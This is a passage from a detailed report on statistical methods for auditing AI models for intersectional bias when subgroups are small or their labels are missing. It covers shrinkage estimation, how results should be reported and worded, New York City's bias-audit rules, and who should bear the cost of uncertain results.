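| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

Because ε is a logarithm, an error of 2.11 means that the estimated ratio between the best and worst cells is wrong by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.34 means it is wrong by a factor of 1.4. The neural network did worse than the direct estimates, so a Bayesian model doesn't always improve on them. The full-data value is only the median of all the models' estimates, which slightly favours methods that agree with the majority.

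Herlihy and colleagues apply shrinkage to any performance metric, using what they call structured regression. They start with the direct estimate for each cell and fit a linear model to these estimates. The model contains a term for each value of each attribute, a separate term for every cell, and terms for other characteristics such as the average number of previous hospital visits. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that minimise:

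sum over cells of (fitted value − direct estimate)² / (variance of the direct estimate) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

Dividing by the variance gives imprecise cells less influence. The λ term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero, so a cell gets its own adjustment only if its data support one. The model reproduces the direct estimates when λ is zero and gives every cell the same value when λ is very large. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

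One test of the method used American hospital records of patients with diabetes. A model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and nearly 74,000 admissions served as the true population. Repeated samples of 5,000 were drawn from these admissions, and were each divided into 32 cells by race, age and gender. Almost half the cells had fewer than 25 people. The 2,689 women in one sample included only six Hispanic women aged 80 or over.

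The researchers compared five ways of estimating six metrics, including the false negative rate:

- Direct estimates.
- Model-based metrics, an earlier method that models the scores a system produces.
- The James–Stein estimator, which shrinks every cell by the same proportion whatever its size.
- Empirical Bayes, which shrinks smaller cells more.
- Structured regression.

The last three were substantially more accurate than the others, especially in cells of 25 people or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in those small cells, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger ones. Their similar results suggest that shrinking the estimates at all matters more than the choice among these three methods. Structured regression also gave intervals up to 20% narrower than those for direct estimates, and they contained the true value about as often as stated. The intervals from model-based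 metrics were narrower still, but missed the true value too often.

The researchers found no significant differences in false negative rates between cells, but the intervals were still wide after shrinkage, so they treat the question as unsettled.

Analysts can use the same regression to test for an interaction by checking whether adding an interaction term improves the fit. Herlihy and colleagues tried this on speech recognition errors for Black and white men and women, with 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. They found a significant interaction between race and gender when they treated each recording as independent, but only evidence of separate race and gender effects when they first averaged the errors for each speaker. The analysis by speaker is more credible because one person's recordings tend to produce similar errors.

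They also tried the test on artificial data with known patterns. It correctly detected an interaction between age and race when they had included one, and found none in two other datasets that had none. In a fourth dataset, the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, but the test still reported a highly significant interaction. This was probably because the model used each cell's average number of diagnoses in the sample, which differed by chance from the true average. An unexplained interaction can therefore arise because the analyst has measured some other characteristic imprecisely.

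### Adding predictions for unlabelled cases

The estimate for a cell depends heavily on the prediction it is shrunk towards. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) improve that prediction with information about ungraded cases. Their method addresses a shortage of outcome labels, not of protected attributes, so it would suit a hospital that knows every patient's age and ethnicity but has confirmed diagnoses for only a few. It would not help the employer, which knows whom the model rejected but lacks the ages.

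The method has two steps:

1. Correct each subgroup's estimate using a prediction for every case. Suppose a system's predicted score averages 80% over all the questions in a subgroup, but on the graded questions its true score is 5 points lower than predicted. The corrected estimate is 75%. A tuning factor reduces the influence of the predictions if they are poor.
2. Shrink the corrected estimate towards a regression on the subgroup's characteristics, such as its average prediction. The weight has the same formula as in the hiring example.

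An extended version also shares information between related subgroups, such as different types of mathematics question.

The researchers tested the method by estimating the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task. They graded 10% of 9,324 questions, or about 27 for each type, and repeated this 100 times. The weak predictions were another model's answers, and the strong ones were the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table shows the typical error in percentage points:

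| Method | Weak predictions | Strong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Corrected, without tuning | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Corrected, with tuning | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Direct estimate shrunk towards a common average | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Corrected and shrunk | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Corrected and shrunk, using related subgroups | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Shrinking towards a common average reduced the error by only 2%, while the full method with strong predictions reduced it by 27%, so most of the gain came from the extra information. Simple shrinkage had worked much better in the hospital data, probably because many of those cells were smaller. Pooling alone therefore may not improve the estimates much.

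The other test used 68,371 user ratings of satisfaction with chatbot responses, on a scale from 1 to 100. Language model and type of conversation defined 63 subgroups. When the estimates used only 10% of the ratings, the typical error was 2.5 points for direct estimates and 1.5 points for the best method. Neither test used protected attributes, so the size of the gain in a fairness audit is unknown.

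The method also requires a random sample of labels. Kawano and colleagues show that when responses users had rejected are about twice as likely to enter the sample, the bias in a simple average persists as the sample grows, and the intervals become increasingly misleading. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) offers another approach to scarce outcomes. It combines the scores of several models on labelled and unlabelled cases, and reports errors 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled cases alone.

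### Choosing between models

In the chatbot test, sharing information between related subgroups made the best estimates worse, although it had helped in the phi-4 test. An analyst therefore needs a way to choose between models without knowing the true rates. The obvious method is to hold back some labelled cases, fit each model to the rest and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the held-back cases. But those direct estimates contain errors of their own:

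average squared difference = model's squared error + variance of the held-back estimate − 2 × covariance between the two estimates

Suppose a model's typical error is 3 points and the held-back estimate has a standard error of 9 points. If the two errors are independent, the average squared difference between the model's estimate and the held-back estimate is 9 + 81 = 90, so the model appears to be wrong by about 9.5 points.

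Kawano and colleagues divide the sample into five parts, hold back each in turn, and estimate and remove two distortions in the comparison. The first comes from the random division into parts, and the second from taking all five parts from the same sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually many errors, most of its parts will too, and a model that reproduces the excess will look better than it is.

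The researchers compared this score with three alternatives over 100 samples of chatbot ratings:

| Way of choosing between models | True typical error of the chosen model | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation with both corrections | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Cross-validation without corrections | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Half the labels held back | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the labels held back | 1.68 | 3.54 |

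The corrections barely changed which model the analyst would choose, but they gave an accurate estimate of that model's likely error. The estimate is accurate on average but can mislead in a single sample. In the sample the researchers describe in detail, the score identified the best of seven candidate models but estimated that model's typical error at 1.1 points, when it was actually 1.5. Calculating the score also requires holding back some labelled cases. Kawano and colleagues say it is still unclear when a model's estimate is reliable for a subgroup with no observed outcomes.

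### Fitted interactions in a multilevel model

A multilevel model estimates effects at several levels at once, such as individuals and the groups they belong to. In the kind Evans and colleagues teach, each cell departs from the additive prediction by a random amount, which the model shrinks toward zero. Other multilevel models fit interactions as ordinary coefficients and may shrink them very little.

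*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) uses the second approach to analyse how 252 people in the United States and India rated the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The model includes a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation, because some people are stricter than others and some conversations are less safe. It also includes interactions of race or ethnicity with gender, age, education and the phase of data collection.

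For most groups, race and gender had no clear effect separately, but they did in combination. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but contradicts itself on whether older or younger raters were more likely to find conversations unsafe.

Adding the interactions improved the predictions only slightly. The model's score for predicting new ratings rose from −47,374 to −47,349 across about 101,000 ratings, and the model still explained 60% of the variation. The score is also a weak test of whether the interactions apply to other people, because it leaves out single ratings while keeping the same raters' other answers in the data.

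Some interactions are estimated from very few raters; only ten raters were Indigenous. The researchers estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.1 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.7. The Bayesian prior allowed for very large effects, so it barely moderated this estimate. A model that shrank the interactions more strongly would probably have given a smaller estimate and a narrower interval.

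### When shrinkage hides a harmed cell

The main objection to shrinkage is that it treats an unusual result as probably a fluke, while an intersectional audit exists partly to find unusual results. If the model harms only one cell, its estimate moves towards the average for that reason. The table shows what would happen over many samples of 25 older people in group B, using the prediction of 22.5% and the weight of 0.26:

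| True rejection rate | Average combined estimate | Typical error, direct | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 27.5% | 23.8% | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 35% | 25.8% | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 40% | 27.1% | 9.8 points | 13.1 points |

Shrinkage halves the error for a cell whose true rate differs from its predicted rate by the typical 5 points. If the true rate is above about 35%, shrinkage increases the error and biases the estimate toward understating the harm. It can therefore reduce the average error across cells while worsening the estimate for the cell that matters most.

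The employer could report both the direct estimate of 32%, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 52%, and the combined estimate of 25%, with an interval of about 17% to 33%. Readers could then see how much the model changed the result. The direct estimate seems the better trigger for an investigation, since missing a serious harm is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. The combined estimate is the better single guess if the model's assumptions are reasonable.

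Testing predictions on held-back data can show whether the model works well across cells, but it is a much weaker check on any particular small cell. For example, holding back another 25 older people from group B would give a second direct estimate with a standard error of more than 8 points, so the analyst would learn more by adding them to the original 25.

The analyst can also vary the typical departure, which is the part of the prior that controls the amount of shrinkage:

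| Assumed typical departure | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 23.0% | 19% to 27% |
| 5 points | 25.0% | 17% to 33% |
| 10 points | 28.1% | 16% to 41% |
| 20 points | 30.6% | 15% to 46% |

Suppose the employer wants to know whether older people in group B have a higher rejection rate than the 16% measured for older people in group A. The evidence looks strongest in the top row, where the cell's own data have the least influence. The interval there is narrow because of the assumption that cells hardly ever depart from their predictions. A result that appears only under such an assumption needs more labels to support it.

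Shrinking towards a prediction without an interaction also makes the estimated interaction smaller. An analyst testing for an interaction should use the direct estimates or a model that includes the interaction, rather than calculate it from the shrunken rates as though they were measurements.

### Merging categories

Many analysts avoid small cells by merging them into a larger category, often called "other". Suppose the employer also had ages for two small ethnic groups, C and D, each with 25 qualified older applicants. The model wrongly rejected 2 of those in group C and 10 of those in group D:

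| | Group C, older | Group D, older |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8% | 40% |
| Shrunk towards 22.5%, with a weight of 0.26 | 19% | 27% |
| Merged | 24% | 24% |

Merging is an extreme form of shrinkage that gives both groups the same rate, however much data there is on either. Ordinary shrinkage leaves a visible difference, which would increase with more labels. In this example, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference that merging removes. The merged rate also depends on each group's share of applicants. If twice as many people from group D applied next year, the rate for "other" would rise even if the model treated each group as before.

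Homan and colleagues estimated that raters in their "Other" category were 2.6 times as likely as white raters to give an answer other than "safe". Of the seven raters in this category, four were Middle Eastern or North African, one identified as "Other" and two preferred not to state their race. The estimate can't show whether the Middle Eastern and North African raters had a distinctive view or the other three did. Their Indigenous category also combined very different groups, including Alaska Natives, Mexican Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders.

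The researchers merged these groups partly to protect the raters' anonymity. Shrinkage would not do this, because a published estimate for a cell of one or two people can reveal how they answered, even after a model has adjusted it. But when noisy estimates are the only reason to merge groups, shrinkage loses less information. Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans with "other" in the census data, and Asian people and Native Americans with "other" in the reoffending data. They acknowledge that their method's advantage would probably have been larger if they had kept the groups separate.

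## Reporting the results and the gaps

Readers of a fairness audit usually see the report but not the data behind it. If the report lists only the disparities the analyst found, readers can't tell whether a subgroup it doesn't mention did well, had too few people to judge, or had no labels.

### Four statuses

The analyst can prevent this by giving every planned comparison one of four statuses. Their definitions depend on a tolerance, which is the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The analyst should choose the tolerance before seeing the results. The employer's tolerance is 5 percentage points.

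| Status | When it applies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity found | The 95% interval excludes zero | Investigate the cause |
| Disparity of a stated size ruled out | The whole interval is within the tolerance | Nothing more for this comparison |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes zero and extends beyond the tolerance | Test more people |
| Not assessable | Labels are missing, and the bounds would include zero and extend beyond the tolerance even with unlimited data of the same kind | Obtain labels or better outside data |

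An interval from 1 to 3 points excludes zero but is within the tolerance. The employer would then report that it had ruled out a gap of 5 points and that there is probably a small gap.

Suppose the employer has to publish its results before it has any ages for group B. It also knows every applicant's sex, and half of each ethnic group are women. The model wrongly rejected 86 of 800 women and 98 of 800 men in group A, and 40 of 200 women and 32 of 200 men in group B. For the employer's six planned comparisons, the results table would be:

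| Comparison | Label coverage | Wrongly rejected | Gap in points (95% interval or bounds) | Minimum detectable effect | Assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B against group A | Ethnicity: 100% | 72 of 400; 184 of 1,600 | +6.5 (2.4 to 10.6) | 5.8 points | None | Disparity found |
| Older against younger, group A | Age: 100% | 64 of 400; 120 of 1,200 | +6.0 (2.0 to 10.0) | 5.7 points | None | Disparity found |
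| Women against men | Sex: 100% | 126 of 1,000; 130 of 1,000 | −0.4 (−3.3 to +2.5) | 4.2 points | None | Gap of 5 points ruled out |
| Women against men, group B | Sex: 100% | 40 of 200; 32 of 200 | +4.0 (−3.5 to +11.5) | 10.7 points | None | Inconclusive |
| Older against younger, group B | Age: 0% | 72 of 400, ages unknown | Bounds: −29 to +87 | 13.1 points if all 400 ages were known | 25% of group B are older | Not assessable |
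| Interaction of age and ethnicity | Age: 100% in group A, 0% in group B | As above | Bounds: −36 to +82 | 14.3 points if all 400 ages were known | 25% of group B are older | Not assessable |

These bounds are wider than the earlier ones because they allow for sampling error. The employer should state below the table that both disparities remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons.

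The estimated gap between women and men in group B is smaller than the 5-point tolerance, but the interval includes gaps of more than 11 points. An interval can fit within 5 points of zero only if the minimum detectable effect is below about 7 points, so the employer could have known before the test that this comparison would not rule out a 5-point gap.

Collecting the 100 random ages from the previous section would move the age comparison in group B from "not assessable" to "inconclusive". The estimated gap was 18.7 points, with an interval from about −1 to +39. The employer would then know that more ages could resolve the comparison.

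Outside data can have the same effect. The statistics on trainee and senior jobs put the age gap in group B between 2.7 and 29.3 points, or between about −7 and +39 after allowing for sampling error. That result is also inconclusive, because a larger sample could move the lower limit above zero even if nobody in group B gave their age.

In their audit of a system for approving medical treatments, Selvaraj and colleagues use similar categories but a stricter definition of a disparity. They require the whole interval to lie outside their tolerance of 5 points, so they would call the employer's ethnic gap inconclusive. Their definition is suited to judging whether a gap is large enough to matter, while an interval that excludes zero shows only that a gap exists. Auditors should state which definition they use.

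Two reasonable criteria conflicted in their result for race. The interval for the difference in error rates between non-white and white patients ran from −4.8 to +3.7 points, which was within the tolerance. But the test had only 51% power to detect a 5-point gap, below the 80% they required, so they reported the result as inconclusive. This was cautious, since the interval excluded a 5-point gap, but it seems justified because the interval extended past 5 points once they adjusted for the medical guideline and another attribute.

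### Wording the findings

"No disparity found" is the most misleading description of a comparison that nobody could make. It is literally true, but readers will assume that the analyst looked for a disparity and could have found one. The table gives more accurate wording for this and other results:

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "No disparity was found for older people in group B." | "We could not test whether the model treats older people in group B differently, because we have no ages for anyone in group B." |
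| "The model treats women and men in group B equally." | "The result for women and men in group B is inconclusive. The gap could be anything from 3.5 points in women's favour to 11.5 points against them." |
| "There was no significant difference between women and men." | "Any overall gap between women and men is unlikely to exceed 5 points in either direction." |
| "The model wrongly rejects older applicants 6 points more often." | "In group A, the model wrongly rejects older applicants 6 points more often. We do not know the gap in group B." |
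| "We had ages for 80% of applicants." | "We had ages for everyone in group A and nobody in group B." |
| "The model wrongly rejects 22.5% of older people in group B." | "If a quarter of group B were older and its age gap matched group A's, the rate for older people in group B would be 22.5%. We cannot check whether the gaps match." |

The gaps also belong in the summary, since many people read nothing else. "We found disparities in two of the four comparisons we tested" is accurate, but it leaves out the two comparisons that the employer planned and could not test, so the summary should include all six planned comparisons.

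### What published studies leave out

Many studies report no fairness results. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe Covid-19. None evaluated a fairness metric. Only 24 had any data on race or ethnicity, and none built separate models by race or ethnicity.

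The review covers only two diseases and papers found through Google Scholar in November 2023, so it may not represent clinical models in general. "None" is also slightly too harsh on the field, because the reviewers found that comparing a model's performance between groups, for example by sex or race, was fairly common, although papers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness.

Of the 12 Covid-19 papers about the general population, seven had no information on race or ethnicity. Three of these cited a shortage of diverse data, one assumed that everyone was white, and three gave no explanation. Readers of the last three can't tell whether the researchers lacked the labels or chose not to use them.

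Even a detailed table of participants can hide poor label coverage. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) studied visits to two American emergency departments. At the children's hospital, 38% of visits were by patients whose race was "Other". A note explains that this category includes "unable to answer", "declined to answer" and "unknown", so the table doesn't show how many patients had a known race. A separate row for missing labels would solve this.

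### A proposed disclosure standard

Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should report, based on experiments with American census data. The experiments simulate an audit that compares five ways of training a model, four of them intended to improve fairness or robustness, and recommends one according to a fixed rule. Tomar tested 560 combinations of four prediction tasks, 28 ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, and five random seeds. For each combination, Tomar hid race and sex labels in ten ways and applied four selection rules.

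The recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons between an audit with hidden labels and the same audit with complete labels. It also changed in 53.8% of comparisons between two complete-label audits with different seeds. Without the second figure, a reader would probably blame the missing labels for instability that the audit has even with complete labels.

The two figures are not perfectly comparable because changing the seed also changed which people were in the sample, while hiding labels did not. Hiding labels affected the recommendation less than rerunning the whole audit did, but a rerun on the same people might have changed the recommendation less often than the reruns with new samples did.

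When the experiment hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases. But two of the methods have no effect without group labels, so they produced the same model as ordinary training. The procedure broke such ties alphabetically and counted a different method name as a different recommendation. Counting identical models as the same recommendation reduced the figure to 43.7%.

These experiments don't test an audit whose evaluation labels are missing. Tomar hid labels only from the methods that train or adjust the models, and always kept them for measuring performance and choosing between methods. The results show how missing labels affect the choice of method when the auditor can still measure every cell. The employer can't calculate an error rate for older people in group B, whichever method it uses, so it should not take reassurance from the 37.3% figure.

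The nine items are:

| Question | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | 1. Every method it could have recommended |
| | 2. The selection rule, including any minimum accuracy and how it breaks ties |
| | 3. Which methods gave identical predictions |
| What is the comparison worth? | 4. How often the result changes between seeds with complete labels |
| | 5. The share of labels available and the number of unknown records |
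| | 6. Whether labels are missing at random, and which groups lack them |
| Who bears the cost? | 7. Gaps between intersectional cells, beside each single-attribute gap |
| | 8. Accuracy in the worst cell, beside overall accuracy |
| | 9. Which cell is worst, and how often that changes |

Reporting only the gaps can make a method that lowers accuracy look like an improvement. One of the methods, which sets a different decision threshold for each group, reduced the intersectional gap in error rates by 8.7 points on average. But it also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst cell.

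For a structural gap, item 6 is the most useful. The employer could satisfy item 5 by reporting that it had 80% of ages and 400 were unknown, but item 6 would require it to say that all 400 were in group B. The standard doesn't require intervals, minimum detectable effects or a list of comparisons the auditor could not make, so the employer would still need the results table. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the regulators and other officials it is meant for.

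### New York City's requirements

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) already requires some of this information from employers. They may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. Under *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, the audit of a tool that selects candidates must include:

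- The selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two.
- The impact ratio for each of these categories, which is its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate.
- The number of people left out of the calculations because their category is unknown.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, added the count of unknown people after public consultation, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Like overall label coverage, this single total can't show a structural gap. In the official example, 250 people have an unknown sex or ethnicity and 2,571 have known categories. The 250 could include most members of one ethnic group.

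An audit that met these requirements would not give the employer the information it wants. Age is not a required category, so the report would not show that group B's ages were missing. The law also requires selection rates, not the false negative rates that the employer needs.

Publishing counts as well as ratios lets readers check the results. In the official example, the ethnicity table shows 204 selected out of 408 Hispanic applicants, a rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. In the intersectional table, the counts for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 selected out of 395, a rate of about 44% and a ratio of 0.84. The ethnicity table has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections, which is impossible, so one of the tables must be wrong. The figures by sex match the intersectional table, which suggests the error is in the ethnicity table.

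The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, says that auditors may not use inferred labels. If an employer has too little data, the auditor can use data from other employers or a separate test set, but the summary must explain the source. The department has not set a standard for statistical significance. The law doesn't require an employer to change or withdraw a tool because of the results, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

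The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), but enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks. Enforcement may be improving, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department responsible for it has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The article advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

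### What the 2% exclusion does to a small cell

The New York rules let an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the official example, this means fewer than 52 people. Three of the 14 intersectional cells are small enough:

| Cell | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
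| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Native American or Alaska Native women are the only subgroup in the example with an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the American 80% rule. If the auditor excludes them, the lowest published ratio is 0.806 and the tool appears to meet the rule for everyone.

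The summary must still give the number of applicants in the excluded cell, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding them. A careful reader could calculate the missing ratio by dividing these women's selection rate, 41.2%, by the highest rate, 52.2%. But someone who looks only at the list of ratios would not know that one is missing.

However, a ratio of 0.789 is weak evidence of discrimination. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90. A 95% Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%, or ratios from about 0.4 to 1.2. Instead of using the exclusion, an auditor could report the ratio and the interval and accurately label the result "inconclusive".

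A percentage cutoff is also a poor guide to how precise an estimate is. The rules' other example has only 168 people, so a cell of four is above the 2% cutoff and the auditor has to calculate its ratio. The tool gave three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men a high score. Their 75% rate ties with Hispanic men's for the highest in the example. If Hispanic men's rate had been slightly lower, every other group's rate would have been compared with the rate for these four men.

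### Minimum cell sizes

Researchers use other cutoffs. Tomar ignores cells with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Lett and colleagues use 0.1% of the sample, although their cutoff determines which groups a fairness algorithm tries to correct, not which results they report. The smallest cell that each cutoff allows depends on the size of the sample:

| Cutoff | Sample of 2,000 | Sample of 200,000 |
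|---|---|---|
| 25 people | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 200 |
| 2% | 40 | 4,000 |

In the larger sample, a 2% cutoff could exclude a cell of 3,900 people, even though the margin of error for its selection rate would be less than 2 percentage points. In the smaller sample, a 0.1% cutoff would allow a cell of two people. A fixed minimum number of people is therefore more sensible than a percentage if the purpose is to avoid unreliable estimates.

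Even a fixed minimum can mislead if it counts everyone in a cell, as Tomar's does. The children's hospital data contain 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, but only 11 ended in admission. A model's false negative rate for this group would be calculated from those 11 visits, even before any split by gender. An auditor should apply the minimum to the people who count towards the metric.

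The report should list each excluded cell and its size, whatever the cutoff. Such a cell is usually marked "inconclusive", because data from more people could make the estimate precise enough.

### Withholding figures for privacy

An organisation may also withhold, or suppress, figures for a small cell to protect the people in it. If a report shows that the model rejected both applicants in a cell of two, anyone who can identify those applicants learns what happened to them. The same is true of a larger cell with a rejection rate of 0% or 100%.

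If a report leaves only one cell blank, readers can often work out its figures from the totals. In the New York example, the tool selected 18 of 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, including 11 of 24 men. If the auditor withheld only the women's figures, a reader could subtract and find that the tool selected 7 of 17 women. The auditor would also have to withhold the men's figures or the total, and even then readers might be able to do the same subtraction using the totals for each sex.

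Suppression differs from a structural gap because the organisation has the labels and can do the test, so labelling the cell "not assessable" would be false. The organisation should publish the status of the comparison even if it withholds the numbers, for example: "We tested this subgroup and the result was inconclusive. We have withheld the figures because the subgroup has fewer than ten people." If the organisation finds a disparity, it could describe it in general terms and give the full figures to a regulator.

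In New York, an auditor has less freedom to do this. The rules require the number of applicants and the selection rate even for a category excluded under the 2% option, and the section on bias audits contains no exception for privacy. Merging categories would protect people better but could hide differences between the merged groups.

### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

A report can describe an inconclusive result accurately, but the organisation still has to decide whether to use the model. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, present this as a choice about the burden of proof. They set a minimum level of performance that the model must reach in every group, instead of requiring equal performance, and compare two tests:

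- The optimist's test presumes that the model is fair. It fails the model only if the data show that some group's performance is below the minimum.
- The pessimist's test presumes that the model is unfair. It passes the model only if the data show that every group's performance is above the minimum.

Both tests use the range 1.64 standard errors either side of the measured performance. The optimist's test compares the top of this range with the minimum, and the pessimist's test compares the bottom. Suppose the employer requires the model to accept at least 80% of qualified people in each cell, and has 100 random ages from group B:

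| Cell | Accepted | Range | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger A | 1,080 of 1,200 (90%) | 89% to 91% | Pass | Pass |
| Older A | 336 of 400 (84%) | 81% to 87% | Pass | Pass |
| Younger B | 65 of 75 (87%) | 80.2% to 93% | Pass | Pass |
| Older B | 17 of 25 (68%) | 53% to 83% | Pass | Fail |

The optimist's test would pass this model, and the pessimist's would fail it because of its results for older people in group B. If the employer had tested 100 older people in group B and the model had accepted 68 of them, the range would be 60% to 76% and both tests would fail the model. The optimist's test can therefore pass or fail a model at the same acceptance rate, depending on how large the group is.

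With no ages from group B, the two tests would differ even more. The optimist's test would pass the model because there would be no evidence against it, while the pessimist's test would fail the model however well it worked.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Like Foulds and colleagues, they therefore object to how the metric from Kearns and colleagues weights disparities by group size. With a limit of 0.01, a group smaller than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a 100-point disparity would be within the limit. Both of Himmelreich and colleagues' own tests apply the same minimum to every group, although the optimist's test makes it harder to prove that a small group falls below it.

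They also argue that a fairness metric should not discourage organisations from collecting data. The optimist's test can do so, because more labels might prove that a problem exists. In experiments on 18 standard datasets, however, scores based on either test tended to improve as the researchers added data. This is only partly reassuring, because the extra data was also used for training and so could have improved the models. The employer would be collecting ages to test a finished model, so the new data would not improve it.

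The pessimist's test has a drawback too, because it can fail a good model. Suppose a model accepts 90% of qualified people in every cell. With 25 people in a cell, it passes only if it accepts at least 23 of them, which would happen about 54% of the time. With four such cells, it would pass in all four only about 8% of the time. An organisation might have to abandon a good model for a worse one, or return to human assessors whose error rates nobody has measured.

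Both tests also rely on the standard error formula, which is unreliable in tiny cells. If a cell contains one person and the model accepts them, the cell passes even the pessimist's test. With a Wilson interval and the same multiplier, the lower limit would be 27% and the cell would fail.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's approach may be more appropriate where the ethical risks are greater. It also seems to matter who could have obtained the evidence. Applicants in group B can't run the test themselves, but the employer can ask them for their ages. The employer has little reason to ask if missing evidence counts in its favour.

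Instead of using the model fully or abandoning it, the employer could let it accept applicants but require a person to review every rejection. This would protect older people in group B without anyone needing to know their ages, as long as the reviewers did not simply confirm the model's decisions. Sending only group B's applications to human reviewers would cost less, but it would treat people differently because of their ethnicity and could itself be unlawful.

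Monitoring is a weaker safeguard because applicants bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the employer tested 2,000 qualified applicants a year and learned all their ages, it would need almost six years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point interaction. It could detect a very large disparity much sooner. A monitoring plan should therefore state the date of the next analysis, the smallest disparity that analysis could detect, and the result that would lead the employer to stop using the model.
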